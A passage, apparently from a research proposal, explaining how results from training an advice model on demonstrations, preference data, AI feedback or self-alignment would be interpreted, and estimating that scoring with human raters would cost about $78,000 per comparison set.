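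The common view would gain support if demonstrations did best at $2,000 and adding preferences then improved the quality of the advice without changing what the model recommended. It would lose support if preferences alone did best at every budget, or if adding them changed the recommendations. If demonstrations used as pairs did as well as the version with both kinds of data, the training method would matter more than the kind of data. AI feedback would be an adequate substitute if people rated it as highly as human feedback in all five parts. If only the AI judges did so, that would suggest a blind spot shared by the judges and the AI feedback. If a self-alignment version matched the others, that would show that this task needs no human social examples beyond those in pretraining. If every version, including the untrained one, did about equally well, the starting model would matter most,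 as Murthy and colleagues' results suggest.

Scoring would be expensive because reliably detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 780 different situations for each pair of versions. Comparing the version with both kinds of data against the other five in the table, with five raters per situation at $4 per rating, would cost $78,000 for one part of the test at one budget. That is more than all the training data would cost at that budget, which may be one reason so many studies rely on AI judges.
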